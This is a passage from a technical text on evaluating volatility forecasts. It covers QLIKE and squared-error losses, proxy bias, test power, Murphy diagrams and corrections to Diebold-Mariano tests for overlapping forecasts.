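Infinitely many losses have Patton's form. He narrows them down by requiring that the ranking of forecasts not depend on the units. Switching returns from decimals to percent multiplies every variance by 10,000, which can change the ranking even under a robust loss. Patton constructs a robust loss under which a forecast of 1/3 beats a forecast of 3/2 when the true variance is 1, but the order reverses when both forecasts and the true variance are doubled.

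Rescaling cannot change the ranking if multiplying $y$ and $h$ by the same number $a$ just multiplies the loss by a power of $a$. Apart from constants, the robust losses with this property form a family with one parameter, $b$:

$$L(y,h;b) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{y^{b+2} - h^{b+2}}{(b+1)(b+2)} - \dfrac{h^{b+1}(y-h)}{b+1}, & b \neq -1, -2 \\[2ex] h - y + y\log\dfrac{y}{h}, & b = -1 \\[2ex] \dfrac{y}{h} - \log\dfrac{y}{h} - 1, & b = -2 \end{cases}$$

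Setting $b = 0$ gives half the squared error, and $b = -2$ gives QLIKE. For every $b$, the slope of the loss is $-h^b(y-h)$, so $b$ determines how much an error counts at different levels of variance. A negative $b$ penalises under-prediction more than over-prediction by the same amount, and a positive $b$ does the reverse.

QLIKE is the only proxy-robust loss that depends solely on the ratio of the proxy to the forecast. Multiplying both by $a$ leaves the ratio unchanged, so it must leave such a loss unchanged too. In this family, this scaling multiplies the loss by $a^{b+2}$, which equals 1 for every $a$ only if $b = -2$, the value that gives QLIKE. Squared error is the only robust loss that depends solely on the difference between the proxy and the forecast.

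The distinction matters because variance differs so much between calm and turbulent markets. A forecast that is 20% too low has a QLIKE of 0.027 whether the variance is 1 or 25. Its squared error is 0.04 when the variance is 1 and 25 when the variance is 25, which is 625 times as large.

Two proxy-robust losses can therefore disagree about imperfect forecasts, as squared error and QLIKE did in Patton's application to IBM shares. Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark (2020), in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*, use such disagreements to challenge the practice of considering only proxy-robust losses.

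### Where the formula comes from

QLIKE is short for quasi-likelihood. If a return is normal with mean zero and variance $h$, its probability density is

$$f(r) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi h}}\,\exp\left(-\frac{r^2}{2h}\right)$$

Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −2 gives

$$-2\log f(r) = \log 2\pi + \log h + \frac{r^2}{h}$$

The term $\log 2\pi$ is the same for every forecast, so we can drop it. Putting a general proxy $y$ in place of $r^2$ leaves $\log h + y/h$, which many papers use as their definition of QLIKE. Its lowest value, at $h = y$, is $\log y + 1$. Subtracting this makes the loss zero for a forecast that equals the proxy:

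$$\log h + \frac{y}{h} - \log y - 1 = \frac{y}{h} - \log\frac{y}{h} - 1$$

Maximum likelihood estimation of a GARCH model with normally distributed returns minimises the average QLIKE on the training data, with squared returns as the variance proxy. Many neural networks are trained to minimise squared error instead, which can put them at a disadvantage in a comparison scored with QLIKE.

The two versions give identical loss differentials and so identical Diebold-Mariano statistics, but *Information Flow and Market Risk* (2026) warns against mixing their averages or percentages. Switching from percent to decimals lowers every value of the shorter version, $\log h + y/h$, by $\log 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$, so saying that one model's average is 5% lower means little in that version. The shorter version still works when the proxy is zero, for instance when the proxy is the squared return and a share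 closes at the previous day's price. *Estimation History and Retransformation in Machine-Learning Range-Variance Forecasting* (2026) uses it and notes that average losses can then be negative.

Although the derivation starts from normal returns, QLIKE has the right minimum without them. Let $\mu$ be the conditional mean of the proxy. The part of the expected loss that depends on the forecast is

$$\log h + \frac{\mu}{h}, \qquad \text{with slope} \qquad \frac{1}{h} - \frac{\mu}{h^2} = \frac{h - \mu}{h^2}$$

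The slope is negative when $h$ is below $\mu$ and positive when $h$ is above it, so the best forecast is $\mu$. No other feature of the proxy's distribution affects the best forecast, as long as the expected loss is finite. If the proxy is unbiased, $\mu$ is the true variance.

### What the asymmetry does

Suppose the true variance is 1 and, for now, that we can observe it. A forecast of 0.5 gives a ratio of 2 and a loss of $2 - \log 2 - 1 = 0.307$. A forecast of 2 gives a ratio of 0.5 and a loss of $0.5 + \log 2 - 1 = 0.193$. The loss from forecasting half the true variance is therefore about 1.6 times the loss from forecasting double.

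| Forecast | QLIKE | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.697 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.307 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.027 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 0.023 | 0.06 |
| 1.5 | 0.072 | 0.25 |
| 2.0 | 0.193 | 1.00 |
| 10.0 | 1.403 | 81.00 |

The asymmetry is stronger for errors of equal absolute size. If the true variance is 1, a forecast of 0.5 has more than four times the QLIKE loss of a forecast of 1.5. Squared error gives those two forecasts the same loss, but it penalizes forecasting double the true variance four times as much as forecasting half of it. For small errors, QLIKE is nearly symmetric and equals about half the squared proportional error. As the forecast approaches zero, the loss grows without limit, so a single forecast near zero can determine the result of a comparison.

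The asymmetry suits many users. A bank that underestimates risk may hold too little capital, which is usually worse than holding somewhat too much.

Noise in the proxy does not change the difference in expected QLIKE between two forecasts. Suppose the true variance is 1 and the forecasts are 0.5 and 2. If the proxy is the squared return and returns are normal, the expected QLIKE of every forecast rises by 1.27, so the two expected losses are 1.577 and 1.463. With realized variance from 78 returns as the proxy, they are 0.320 and 0.206. The difference is 0.114 in both cases, the same as with the true variance.

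QLIKE favours the higher of two forecasts that miss the true variance by the same percentage in opposite directions. With an unbiased proxy, a forecast that is always 10% too high has an expected loss 0.004 above that of the true variance, and one that is always 10% too low has an expected loss 0.006 above it. Pollok writes that this asymmetry leads QLIKE to "incorrectly favor positively biased forecasts", but that is not true when one of the competing forecasts is the true variance.

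Under other asymmetric losses, the best forecast is biased. Suppose a user loses 3 for each unit of under-prediction and 1 for each unit of over-prediction. The best forecast is then the 75th percentile of the proxy. If the proxy is the squared return and returns are normal, that is 1.32 times the true variance. The forecast is deliberately high because under-prediction brings the larger loss. Economists such as Clive Granger have often started from a loss like this and worked out the best forecast for it. Patton instead starts from a user who wants the conditional variance and asks which losses make it the best forecast.

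At any forecast $h$, the slope of QLIKE is $(h-y)/h^2$, where $y$ is the proxy. Proxies one unit above and one unit below the forecast give slopes of equal size and opposite sign, so the forecaster gains nothing by forecasting too high. Under the 3-to-1 loss, the slope is three times as steep when the proxy is above the forecast as when it is the same distance below.

### When the proxy is biased

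All of this depends on an unbiased proxy. If the proxy is on average $k$ times the true variance, the forecast that minimizes expected QLIKE is also $k$ times the true variance, and the same is true for squared error.

A common example is realized variance that leaves out the overnight price change. Suppose that a quarter of the variance of a stock's close-to-close return arises overnight. A GARCH model fitted to close-to-close returns predicts the full variance, while a neural network trained on realized variance predicts 75% of it. Even if both are exactly right about their own targets, GARCH has the higher expected QLIKE by

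$$0.75 - \log 0.75 - 1 = 0.038$$

That is two and a half times the 0.015 difference in the worked example with 1,000 test days. A significant result would then show only that the two models forecast different quantities. The researcher can add the squared overnight return to the proxy, or have both models forecast the variance during trading hours.

More generally, under QLIKE the differential is

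$$d_t = \left(\frac{1}{h_{1,t}} - \frac{1}{h_{2,t}}\right) y_t + \log\frac{h_{1,t}}{h_{2,t}}$$

so a bias of $\delta_t$ in the proxy shifts the expected differential by the average of $(1/h_{1,t} - 1/h_{2,t})\,\delta_t$. A proxy that is too high favours the higher forecast. The bias can distort the result even if it averages to zero over the sample, for example if the proxy is too high in calm markets and too low in turbulent ones.

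A first check is to compare the proxy's average with the average squared close-to-close return over the same days. This can reveal a gap of 25% but not a small one, because even if the variance never changed, the average of 1,000 squared normal returns would have a standard error of about 4.5%.

Some authors limit their claims instead. *Information Flow and Market Risk* uses a smoothed measure built from opening, high, low and closing prices, and says that Patton's conditions do not prove it unbiased. *Estimation History and Retransformation in Machine-Learning Range-Variance Forecasting* treats its own range-based measure as the forecast target. The Diebold-Mariano test is then valid for that measure, though the result may not hold for the true variance.

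Li and Patton (2017), in *Asymptotic Inference about Predictive Accuracy using High Frequency Data*, note that exact unbiasedness is hard to verify, and unlikely for measures such as bipower variation, which multiplies neighbouring absolute returns to limit the effect of price jumps. They instead assume that the proxy's error shrinks fast enough as the sampling gets finer. A test with the proxy then has the same rejection rates in the limit as a test with their target, the variance that accumulates during the day, even if the loss is not proxy-robust.

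Typically, the number of test days divided by the number of intraday returns per day must go to zero. With 1,000 days of five-minute data the ratio is about 13, but the test still worked well in their simulations. One compared GARCH with HAR under squared error of logarithms. A nominal 5% test rejected a true null hypothesis in 6% to 9% of runs with the true target, and in 5% to 9% with realized variance computed at intervals from five seconds to half an hour. When prices jumped and the proxy was half-hourly bipower variation, the rate fell to 3% or 4%, compared with 7% to 9% with the true target.

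### How better proxies raise power

An unbiased but noisy proxy gives the right expected differential, but it takes longer to detect. Holzmann and Klar (2021), in *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation*, show this from the straight-line form of the differential. For QLIKE, given the two forecasts,

$$\mathrm{Var}(d_t \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}) = \left(\frac{1}{h_{1,t}} - \frac{1}{h_{2,t}}\right)^2 \mathrm{Var}(y_t \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1})$$

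A proxy with half the variance therefore halves this part of the noise and leaves the expected differential alone.

Suppose the true variance is always 1, returns are normal, and a forecast of 1.25 is compared with the exact forecast. The expected QLIKE differential is 0.023. With squared daily returns as the variance proxy, the differential has a daily standard deviation of $0.2 \times 1.41 = 0.28$, and a two-sided 5% test needs about 1,170 days for 80% power. With realized variance from 78 intraday returns a day, the standard deviation is 0.032 and the same formula gives 15 days. The normal approximation is unreliable in a sample that small, but the calculation shows how much a more precise proxy can reduce the number of days needed.

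Real gains are smaller because the loss differential also varies for reasons unrelated to the proxy. A network may have a large advantage on some days and none on others, and this variation would remain even if we could observe the true variance.

Holzmann and Klar also simulated 1,500 days from a GARCH(1,1) process and compared 1,000 forecasts from a GARCH(1,1) model with those from an ARCH(1) model, which uses only the latest squared return. The GARCH model should forecast better because it matches the process that generated the data.

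| Loss and proxy | Test statistic in favour of GARCH |
|---|---|
| Squared error, squared daily return | 0.79 |
| Squared error, realized variance | 3.98 |
| QLIKE, realized variance | 5.59 |

With squared returns, a researcher could easily have concluded that the simpler model was as good. These figures come from a single simulated series, but averages over 500 series followed the same pattern. Replacing the normal intraday returns with skewed, heavy-tailed ones reduced the gain from realized variance. On 1,261 days of Bitcoin returns, using hourly data for the proxy made little difference under squared error but raised power considerably under QLIKE.

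Patton and Sheppard simulated tests with several loss functions from Patton's family. They used samples of 100 or 250 days and measured variance with either squared returns or half-hourly realized variance. QLIKE also did well here, with the highest power in three of the four combinations. They expect squared error to do even worse on real returns, which have more extreme values than the normally distributed returns they simulated.

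In a related test of whether a single forecast is optimal, 100 days of half-hourly realized variance gave about as much power as 1,000 days of squared returns. Half-hourly prices are also largely free of the trading noise that can bias realized variance computed over very short intervals. When a finer proxy might be biased, a coarser one is often safer, because a longer test period can make up for random error but not for bias.

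## Can squared error and QLIKE pick different winners?

Squared error and QLIKE are both proxy-robust, so the true variance minimizes expected loss under either one. But every real forecast misses the true variance, and two imperfect forecasts can rank differently under the two losses.

Suppose 90% of days are calm, with a variance of 1, and the other 10% are turbulent, with a variance of 25. Forecast A is wrong only on calm days, when it is too high, and forecast B is wrong only on turbulent days, when it is too low.

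| Forecast | Calm days (variance 1) | Turbulent days (variance 25) | Expected squared error | Expected QLIKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 25 | 0.225 | 0.065 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.003 |

A wins on squared error and B wins on QLIKE. B's error of 5 on a turbulent day is ten times A's error of 0.5 on a calm day, so its squared error is 100 times as large. That far outweighs the rarity of turbulent days. QLIKE depends on the error relative to the variance, and B's forecast is only 20% too low while A's is 50% too high.

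The two losses would still disagree with more data or a better proxy. With enough days, the Diebold-Mariano test would reject equal predictive ability under both losses, in favor of a different forecast under each. In Patton's family of losses, where $b = 0$ is squared error and $b = -2$ is QLIKE, the winner changes at about $b = -0.86$.

### When all proxy-robust losses agree

*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2019) gives three conditions under which squared error and QLIKE must pick the same winner: one forecaster has all the other's information and some further useful information, both models are correctly specified, and neither has estimation error. The better-informed forecast then has the lower expected loss under both measures, and under every other loss that makes the mean the best forecast. If any condition fails, the ranking can depend on the loss.

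Comparisons of volatility models rarely meet any of these conditions. GARCH uses daily returns and HAR uses realized variance, so neither model uses all the information the other does. Both models are approximations, and researchers estimate their parameters from limited data.

In one of Patton's simulations, estimation error makes the ranking of two forecasts depend on the loss function. The data come from a persistent process with five lags. One forecast is the latest value, and the other comes from the correct five-lag model, estimated on 100 observations. The simple forecast has the lower squared error, but the estimated model does better under losses that put much more weight on large values.

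Even when two forecasters make perfect use of their information, which one has the lower expected loss can depend on the loss function. In another of Patton's examples, this happens when one forecaster sees a moderate shock that occurs half the time and the other sees a large shock that occurs 5% of the time.

### Patton's comparison on IBM shares

In an earlier paper, Patton compared two simple forecasts of the variance of IBM's daily return over 2,500 days ending in December 2003. One was the average squared return over the previous 60 days. The other was RiskMetrics, a formula from the bank J.P. Morgan that gives recent days more weight:

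$$h_t = 0.94\,h_{t-1} + 0.06\,r_{t-1}^2$$

The table shows Diebold-Mariano statistics for four losses from the family. Positive values favour RiskMetrics.

| Proxy | $b = 1$ | Squared error ($b = 0$) | QLIKE ($b = -2$) | $b = -5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared daily return | −1.58 | −0.59 | 1.94 | −0.17 |
| 65-minute realized variance | −1.66 | −0.80 | 2.21 | 0.25 |
| 15-minute realized variance | −1.30 | −0.03 | 2.73 | 1.63 |
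| 5-minute realized variance | −1.35 | −0.13 | 2.41 | 0.65 |

Under QLIKE, RiskMetrics is significantly better than the rolling window at the 5% level with all three versions of realized variance, and at the 10% level with squared returns. Under squared error, the results tend to favour the rolling window, but the difference is never significant.

The pattern may arise because the two forecasts react differently to large moves. A 10% fall gives a squared return of 100, which adds 6 to the next day's RiskMetrics forecast but only 1.7 to the rolling average. If the market then calms quickly, the RiskMetrics forecast is far too high for some days, which raises squared error much more than QLIKE.

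The results do not prove that the two losses have different winners, because a statistic of −0.13 is compatible with RiskMetrics having the lower expected loss under squared error too. The winners could still differ, because further tests showed that neither forecast was optimal.

Several other studies have found rankings that change with the loss. *Foundation Time-Series AI Model for Realized Volatility Forecasting* (2025) cites earlier work in which Realized GARCH beat EGARCH, an asymmetric GARCH model, under QLIKE but lost to it under squared error. Realized GARCH adds realized variance to the GARCH equations. In *Forecasting U.S. equity market volatility with attention and sentiment to the economy* (2025), most models changed rank when the loss changed. A HAR model with added measures of attention to the stock market ranked first under QLIKE. It improved on plain HAR by only 1.04% on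 average, though it did better on about 80% of the stocks.

### Which loss detects a difference more easily?

When both losses favour the same forecast, QLIKE often needs fewer days of data to detect the difference. Patton and Sheppard found this in simulations where returns followed a GARCH(1,1) process. One forecast was the true variance multiplied by random noise with a standard deviation of about 6%. The other had similar noise but came from a GARCH model in which shocks faded too quickly or too slowly.

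The test's power, averaged over the versions of the second forecast, peaked near $b = -2$ (QLIKE) at every sample size from 100 to 1,000 days, except at 100 days with squared returns as the proxy. When the two forecasts were equally accurate, a nominal 5% test rejected in 5% to 7% of runs under QLIKE and 4% to 6% under squared error. With $b = 2$ it rejected in only 2% or 3%, probably because a few huge losses made the normal approximation inaccurate.

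These simulations were designed so that the first forecast was at least as good as the second. The results are therefore a reason to prefer QLIKE when the choice of loss does not affect the ranking, but they do not show which forecast a user should choose in a case like that of A and B.

### An objection to using only proxy-robust losses

Reschenhofer and colleagues argue that researchers rely too heavily on proxy-robust losses, since two of them can give "completely contradictory rankings". They propose two likelihood-based alternatives, one using a t-distribution for daily data and the other an F-distribution for high-frequency data. These are less sensitive to extreme observations but not exactly proxy-robust. For high-frequency data, they also allow squared error on the logarithm of realized variance.

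A loss based on the t-distribution shows what one gains and gives up. With 6 degrees of freedom, and leaving out constants, it is

$$L(r, h) = \log h + 7\log\left(1 + \frac{r^2}{4h}\right)$$

If the return is ten times the forecast volatility, the last term is about 23, while the corresponding term in QLIKE, $r^2/h$, is 100, so one crash affects the average loss much less. But the true variance is the best forecast only if the assumed distribution is right. If returns are normal, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is about 15% above the true variance.

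The best reply to the objection is that the conflicting rankings come from errors in the forecasts, and would arise even if the true variance were observable. Using a loss that is not proxy-robust does not remove them, and it also allows noise in the proxy to make a wrong forecast beat the true variance. A precise proxy does not always prevent this. In Patton and Sheppard's simulation with sudden spikes in variance, the best forecast under squared error of logarithms was only 0.41 times the target, even with a proxy built from five-minute returns.

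Reschenhofer and colleagues are still right that proxy-robustness alone does not determine a ranking, because infinitely many loss functions are proxy-robust and a researcher must still choose among them.

### Choosing the loss before the test

The simplest solution is to choose the loss in advance, based on what the forecast is for. QLIKE suits a fund that adjusts its holdings to keep its volatility constant. If the fund scales its position by $1/\sqrt{h}$, where $h$ is the variance forecast, the variance of its return is proportional to $\sigma^2/h$, so only the ratio of true variance to forecast matters. Squared error is a closer match for a dealer in variance swaps, which are contracts that pay the difference between realized variance and an agreed level. The dealer loses the same amount from an error of 5 whether the variance is 10 or 50.

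In a later paper, Patton recommends that whoever commissions forecasts announce the exact loss rather than only ask for the mean, so that forecasters can fit their models to that loss. The choice matters because the best parameters of a misspecified model depend on the loss. In Patton's example, the outcome depends on the square of a predictor, but the forecaster fits a straight line. The best slope is 2 under squared error, but 1 or 4 under two asymmetric losses, even though the mean is the best forecast under all three. With little data, however, fitting with a different loss may give steadier estimates and better forecasts.

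*Deployment-Side Adaptiveness in Multi-Horizon Volatility Forecasting* (2026) shows that the loss used for selection matters too. It compares ways of combining a model's forecasts, all selected by squared error on validation data. Learned linear combinations gave some of the largest reductions in squared error on the test data, but they improved QLIKE less consistently. Simpler combinations beat the default on squared error about as often, and when they did, they were more likely to beat it on QLIKE too.

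When the forecasts have no single obvious use, an author can choose one main loss and report a second one too. *Estimation History and Retransformation in Machine-Learning Range-Variance Forecasting* names QLIKE as its main loss and also reports squared error. Making squared error the main loss is just as defensible, if the author chooses it before seeing the results. Someone who runs both tests and reports only the significant one has two chances of a false positive.

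### Testing a whole class of losses

It is also possible to ask whether one forecast is better under every loss in the class. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) made this practical by showing that all losses for which the mean is the best forecast are weighted sums of very simple ones. For a threshold $\theta$, the simple loss is, up to a constant,

$$S_\theta(y,h) = \begin{cases} |y - \theta| & \text{if } \theta \text{ lies between } h \text{ and } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

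One can think of $\theta$ as the variance above which a user buys protection. A forecast causes a loss only if it leads to the wrong decision, and the loss grows with the distance between the outcome and $\theta$. Squared error gives every threshold the same weight, while QLIKE weights each threshold by $1/\theta^2$.

A Murphy diagram plots the average of this simple loss against $\theta$ for each forecast. If one forecast's curve is never above the other's, that forecast's average loss is no higher under any loss in the class. In the example at the start of this section, A has losses only at thresholds between 1 and 1.5, and B only between 20 and 25, so neither dominates. B has the lower QLIKE loss because QLIKE gives a threshold of 1.25 about 300 times as much weight as one of 22.

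These diagrams avoid an arbitrary choice of loss, but as *Murphy Diagrams* (2017) points out, they can be inconclusive when neither forecast dominates. Chance can also make two curves cross in a finite sample, so a visible crossing does not prove that the expected losses cross.

In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter*, Barendse and Patton (2020) developed a test of the null hypothesis that forecast A is at least as good as forecast B under every loss in a chosen class. The researcher calculates a version of the Diebold-Mariano statistic for each loss, with positive values favouring B, and takes the largest. The largest of many statistics tends to be higher than any single one, so the usual critical value of 1.645 is too low. The researcher finds the right value by repeatedly resampling blocks of consecutive days, which preserves the short-run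 dependence between days, and recording how large the maximum becomes by chance.

A rejection means that B is better under at least one loss, but not necessarily all. To test whether B is better under every loss, Barendse and Patton describe a version that uses the smallest statistic instead. In their simulations, the main test had good size and power. A Wald test, which combines the results for several losses into one statistic, rejected a true null hypothesis up to 50% of the time at a nominal 5% level. A Bonferroni correction, which makes each separate test stricter, had low power.

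### Separating calibration from discrimination

When two losses disagree, it helps to know what kind of mistake each forecast makes. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, split the average loss into three parts:

$$\text{average loss} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Calculating miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty starts with fitting a straight line that predicts the outcome from the forecast. Miscalibration is how much the average loss falls when the fitted values replace the original forecasts. Discrimination is the average loss of a constant forecast minus that of the fitted values, so it measures how well the forecast separates calm days from turbulent ones. Uncertainty is the average loss of the constant forecast and is the same for every model.

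In the example, A's and B's forecasts both discriminate perfectly. The line $-0.53 + 1.02h$ turns A's forecasts into 1 and 25, and $-0.26 + 1.26h$ does the same for B's. All of their losses therefore come from miscalibration, and squared error and QLIKE rank the forecasts differently only because they penalize that miscalibration differently. A forecaster who could estimate these lines from earlier data could correct both sets of forecasts, and the two losses would no longer rank them differently.

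Dimitriadis and Puke applied the method to daily variance forecasts for S&P 500 futures from 2008 to the start of 2022, using QLIKE:

| Model | Average loss | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 1.775 | 0.034 | 6.732 | 8.473 |
| GARCH | 2.522 | 0.000 | 5.951 | 8.473 |

The Diebold-Mariano test favours HAR over GARCH at the 1% level. But a standard calibration test, which checks whether the fitted line has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, rejects HAR (p = 0.001) and not GARCH (p = 0.991), so a researcher who used only that test would choose GARCH. HAR is still the more accurate forecast because its advantage in discrimination, 0.781, is more than twenty times what it loses through miscalibration.

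Dimitriadis and Puke also provide tests of whether two forecasts have equal miscalibration or equal discrimination. In their simulations, these tests could detect differences more often than the Diebold-Mariano test when the forecasts differed only in miscalibration or only in discrimination. The decomposition still requires a choice of loss, because both components are differences in average loss and change in size if squared error replaces QLIKE.

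## How do long horizons, persistence and changing conditions distort the p-value?

With any loss function, the p-value depends on an estimate of the long-run variance of the loss differential. That estimate is most likely to be too low when researchers forecast variance over the next week or month, because they usually make a new forecast every day and the forecast periods overlap.

### Overlapping forecasts

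A 22-day forecast made on Monday evening covers the next 22 trading days. Tuesday's forecast covers a period that starts and ends one day later, so the two periods share 21 days. A crash on any of those days raises realized variance in both periods, and a model that did not predict it has a large loss both times.

If a forecast with a horizon of $H$ days is optimal, nothing the forecaster knew at the time helps to predict its error, so the error comes entirely from news during the next $H$ days. The errors of forecasts made $H$ or more days apart come from separate news, so they are uncorrelated, and the autocorrelation stops at lag $H-1$.

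Even this limited dependence matters a great deal. Suppose that each day brings one independent shock, which enters the loss differential of every forecast covering that day with equal weight. Differentials $j$ days apart then share $22-j$ shocks, so their correlation is $1 - j/22$, and the long-run variance is

$$V = \gamma_0\left[1 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{21}\left(1 - \frac{j}{22}\right)\right] = 22\,\gamma_0$$

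A sample of 1,000 such overlapping loss differentials estimates the mean about as precisely as 45 independent ones would. A test that ignores the overlap uses a standard error 4.7 times too small. At a nominal level of 5%, it rejects a true null hypothesis 68% of the time.

Keeping only every 22nd forecast removes the overlap and, in this simple case, loses almost no precision. But there are 22 possible starting days, and each can give a different p-value.

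### Why real forecasts show more autocorrelation

Volatility forecasts are rarely optimal, and their errors tend to persist, so the loss differential is often autocorrelated even at a one-day horizon.

Estimation can have the same effect. Shin and Schor simulate a forecast that is a rolling average of up to 175 past observations. Consecutive averages use almost the same data, so the loss differential can remain correlated for as many as 174 lags.

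Volatility clustering adds to the problem by creating autocorrelation in the loss differential beyond lag $H-1$, as Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) note in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*. The loss depends on the squared errors, which are autocorrelated when large errors cluster, even if the errors themselves are uncorrelated.

### When the estimated variance is negative

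Diebold and Mariano's original estimate follows the theory for optimal forecasts. It gives full weight to the first $H-1$ autocovariances and none to the rest:

$$\hat V = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{H-1}\hat\gamma_j$$

This estimate of the long-run variance can be negative, even though the true variance cannot. For example, at a horizon of two periods, the four differentials 3, −1, 3 and −1 have a mean of 1. Their deviations from it are 2, −2, 2 and −2, which give $\hat\gamma_0 = 4$ and $\hat\gamma_1 = -3$. The estimate is then $4 + 2(-3) = -2$, and the test statistic cannot be computed because it requires the square root of this estimate.

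Diebold and Mariano expected negative variance estimates to be rare. In simulations by Harvey and colleagues, six-step forecasts produced them over 40% of the time with eight observations, about 20% of the time with 16, and seldom with 64. In settings taken from a study of euro-area inflation, the rate was about 15% for 25 forecasts made eight quarters ahead and about a third for 21 forecasts made twelve quarters ahead. The risk seems to depend on the length of the test period relative to the horizon, so a year of daily forecasts is fairly safe at a 22-day horizon but not at a 120-day one.

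Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero and so automatically rejecting the null hypothesis. Under this rule, a nominal 10% test rejected a true null hypothesis almost half the time in the worst cases. Never rejecting after a negative estimate kept the rate to about 16% or less, but reduced the test's power.

*Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2020) recommends the method that gave the best results at horizons beyond one step. The method splits the loss differential into cycles of different speeds and estimates the long-run variance from the strength of the slowest few. Each strength is a square, so the estimate cannot be negative. The rejection rate stayed below 12%, except in some cases with only eight observations. At a one-step horizon, where the original estimate is always positive,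 the older test had more power.

### The Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction

The truncated estimate also tends to be too low when it is positive. Each sample autocovariance uses deviations from the sample mean, which lies closer to the data than the true mean does. This lowers each autocovariance by about $V/T$, where $T$ is the number of test days. The estimate adds up $2H-1$ autocovariances, counting each nonzero lag twice, so it is too low by a fraction of about $(2H-1)/T$.

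The correction, which `dm.test` applies, multiplies the Diebold-Mariano statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{T + 1 - 2H + H(H-1)/T}{T}}$$

The last term in the numerator is there because a sample of $T$ days has only $T-j$ pairs at lag $j$. For 250 days and a horizon of 22 days,

$$\sqrt{\frac{250 + 1 - 44 + 462/250}{250}} = \sqrt{\frac{208.85}{250}} \approx 0.91$$

The correction reduces a statistic of 2.10 to 1.92. It also replaces the normal distribution with a t-distribution with $T-1$ degrees of freedom, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 1.97. The corrected test no longer rejects at the 5% level. With 1,000 days, the correction multiplies the statistic by 0.98, and at a horizon of one day the factor is almost exactly 1.

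The correction deals only with the bias from estimating the mean. If the differential is correlated beyond lag $H-1$, the corrected test still omits those autocovariances.

### Choosing the bandwidth

The Newey-West method, a common alternative, gives lag $j$ a weight of $1 - j/M$ and gives lags of $M$ or more no weight. These weights keep the estimate from being negative. A common rule for the bandwidth is $M = 4(T/100)^{2/9}$, rounded up, which gives 5 for 250 days and 7 for 1,000.

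This rule does not depend on the horizon. In the 22-day example above, a bandwidth of 7 includes only six of the 21 correlated lags and gives each a reduced weight. The estimated long-run variance is about $6.3\gamma_0$ instead of $22\gamma_0$, so a nominal 5% test on 1,000 days rejects a true null hypothesis about 30% of the time.

A wider bandwidth captures more of the dependence. The default in Shin and Schor's package is $1.3\sqrt{T}$, rounded up, or 42 for 1,000 days. With that bandwidth, the estimate is about $18.2\gamma_0$, which is much closer to the true value. But it is also noisier, because it adds up more autocovariances from the same data. When the estimate is too low, the statistic is too large, and normal critical values don't account for this.

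Fixed-smoothing methods do. They work out how the statistic varies when the variance estimate is itself random, much as Student's t-distribution does for the mean of a small independent sample. For the Newey-West weights, with $b = M/T$, the critical value for a two-sided 5% test is approximately

$$1.96 + 2.97\,b + 0.42\,b^2 - 0.53\,b^3$$

The critical value is 2.09 for 1,000 days and a bandwidth of 42. When the estimate averages the $m$ slowest cycles, as in Coroneo and Iacone's method, the critical value comes from a t-distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom. Their rule sets $m$ to the cube root of $T$, rounded down, so 1,000 days gives 10 cycles and again a critical value of 2.09. A similar method fits cosine waves to the differential. Another option is to split the test period into a few blocks and run an ordinary t-test on the block averages.

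The choice can decide the result in a short sample. Shin and Schor used squared-error loss to compare professional forecasters' estimates of current-quarter US output growth with a forecast of no change, over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016.

| Test | Statistic | 5% critical value | Rejects equal accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with no autocovariances | 2.79 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold | 2.76 | 2.02 | Yes |
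| Newey-West, bandwidth 4 | 2.24 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Newey-West weights, bandwidth 9, fixed-smoothing | 2.26 | 2.64 | No |
| Slowest three cycles | 1.98 | 2.45 | No |
| Four cosine waves | 1.83 | 2.78 | No |
| Five blocks | 2.15 | 2.78 | No |

The two tests with Newey-West weights have almost the same statistic and disagree only because they use different critical values. With fixed-smoothing critical values, the Newey-West test rejects at bandwidths of 1, 2 and 3 but at none of the wider ones. Shin and Schor recommend trusting the fixed-smoothing tests when the results conflict like this.

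Shin and Schor's simulations support the advice for short samples. The next table shows how often nominal 5% tests rejected at a horizon of 12 periods. To compare power fairly, they adjusted each test's critical value so that it rejected a true null hypothesis exactly 5% of the time.

| Test | Size, 75 observations | Size, 1,000 observations | Adjusted power, 75 observations | Adjusted power, 1,000 observations |
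|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.0% | 4.0% | 6.6% | 60.6% |
| Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold | 10.8% | 3.7% | 6.6% | 60.6% |
| Newey-West, narrow bandwidth | 12.7% | 5.5% | 7.6% | 62.8% |
| Wide bandwidth, normal critical value | 11.8% | 5.0% | 6.8% | 62.7% |
| Wide bandwidth, fixed-smoothing critical value | 5.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% | 62.7% |
| Cosine waves | 4.5% | 3.6% | 6.2% | 63.0% |

Widening the bandwidth helps little unless the critical value changes too. With normal critical values, a one-period horizon and 75 observations, a wider bandwidth made the test worse, raising its size from 5.9% to 9.9%. The fixed-smoothing tests lost almost no power, though every test had low power with 75 observations.

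The older tests can be better in long samples if the autocorrelation stops at lag $H-1$, as the theory for optimal forecasts implies. In another set of simulations, where this was true, the original test's size with 1,000 observations was 5% to 6%, compared with 5% to 7% for the fixed-smoothing version of Newey-West.

### Long memory

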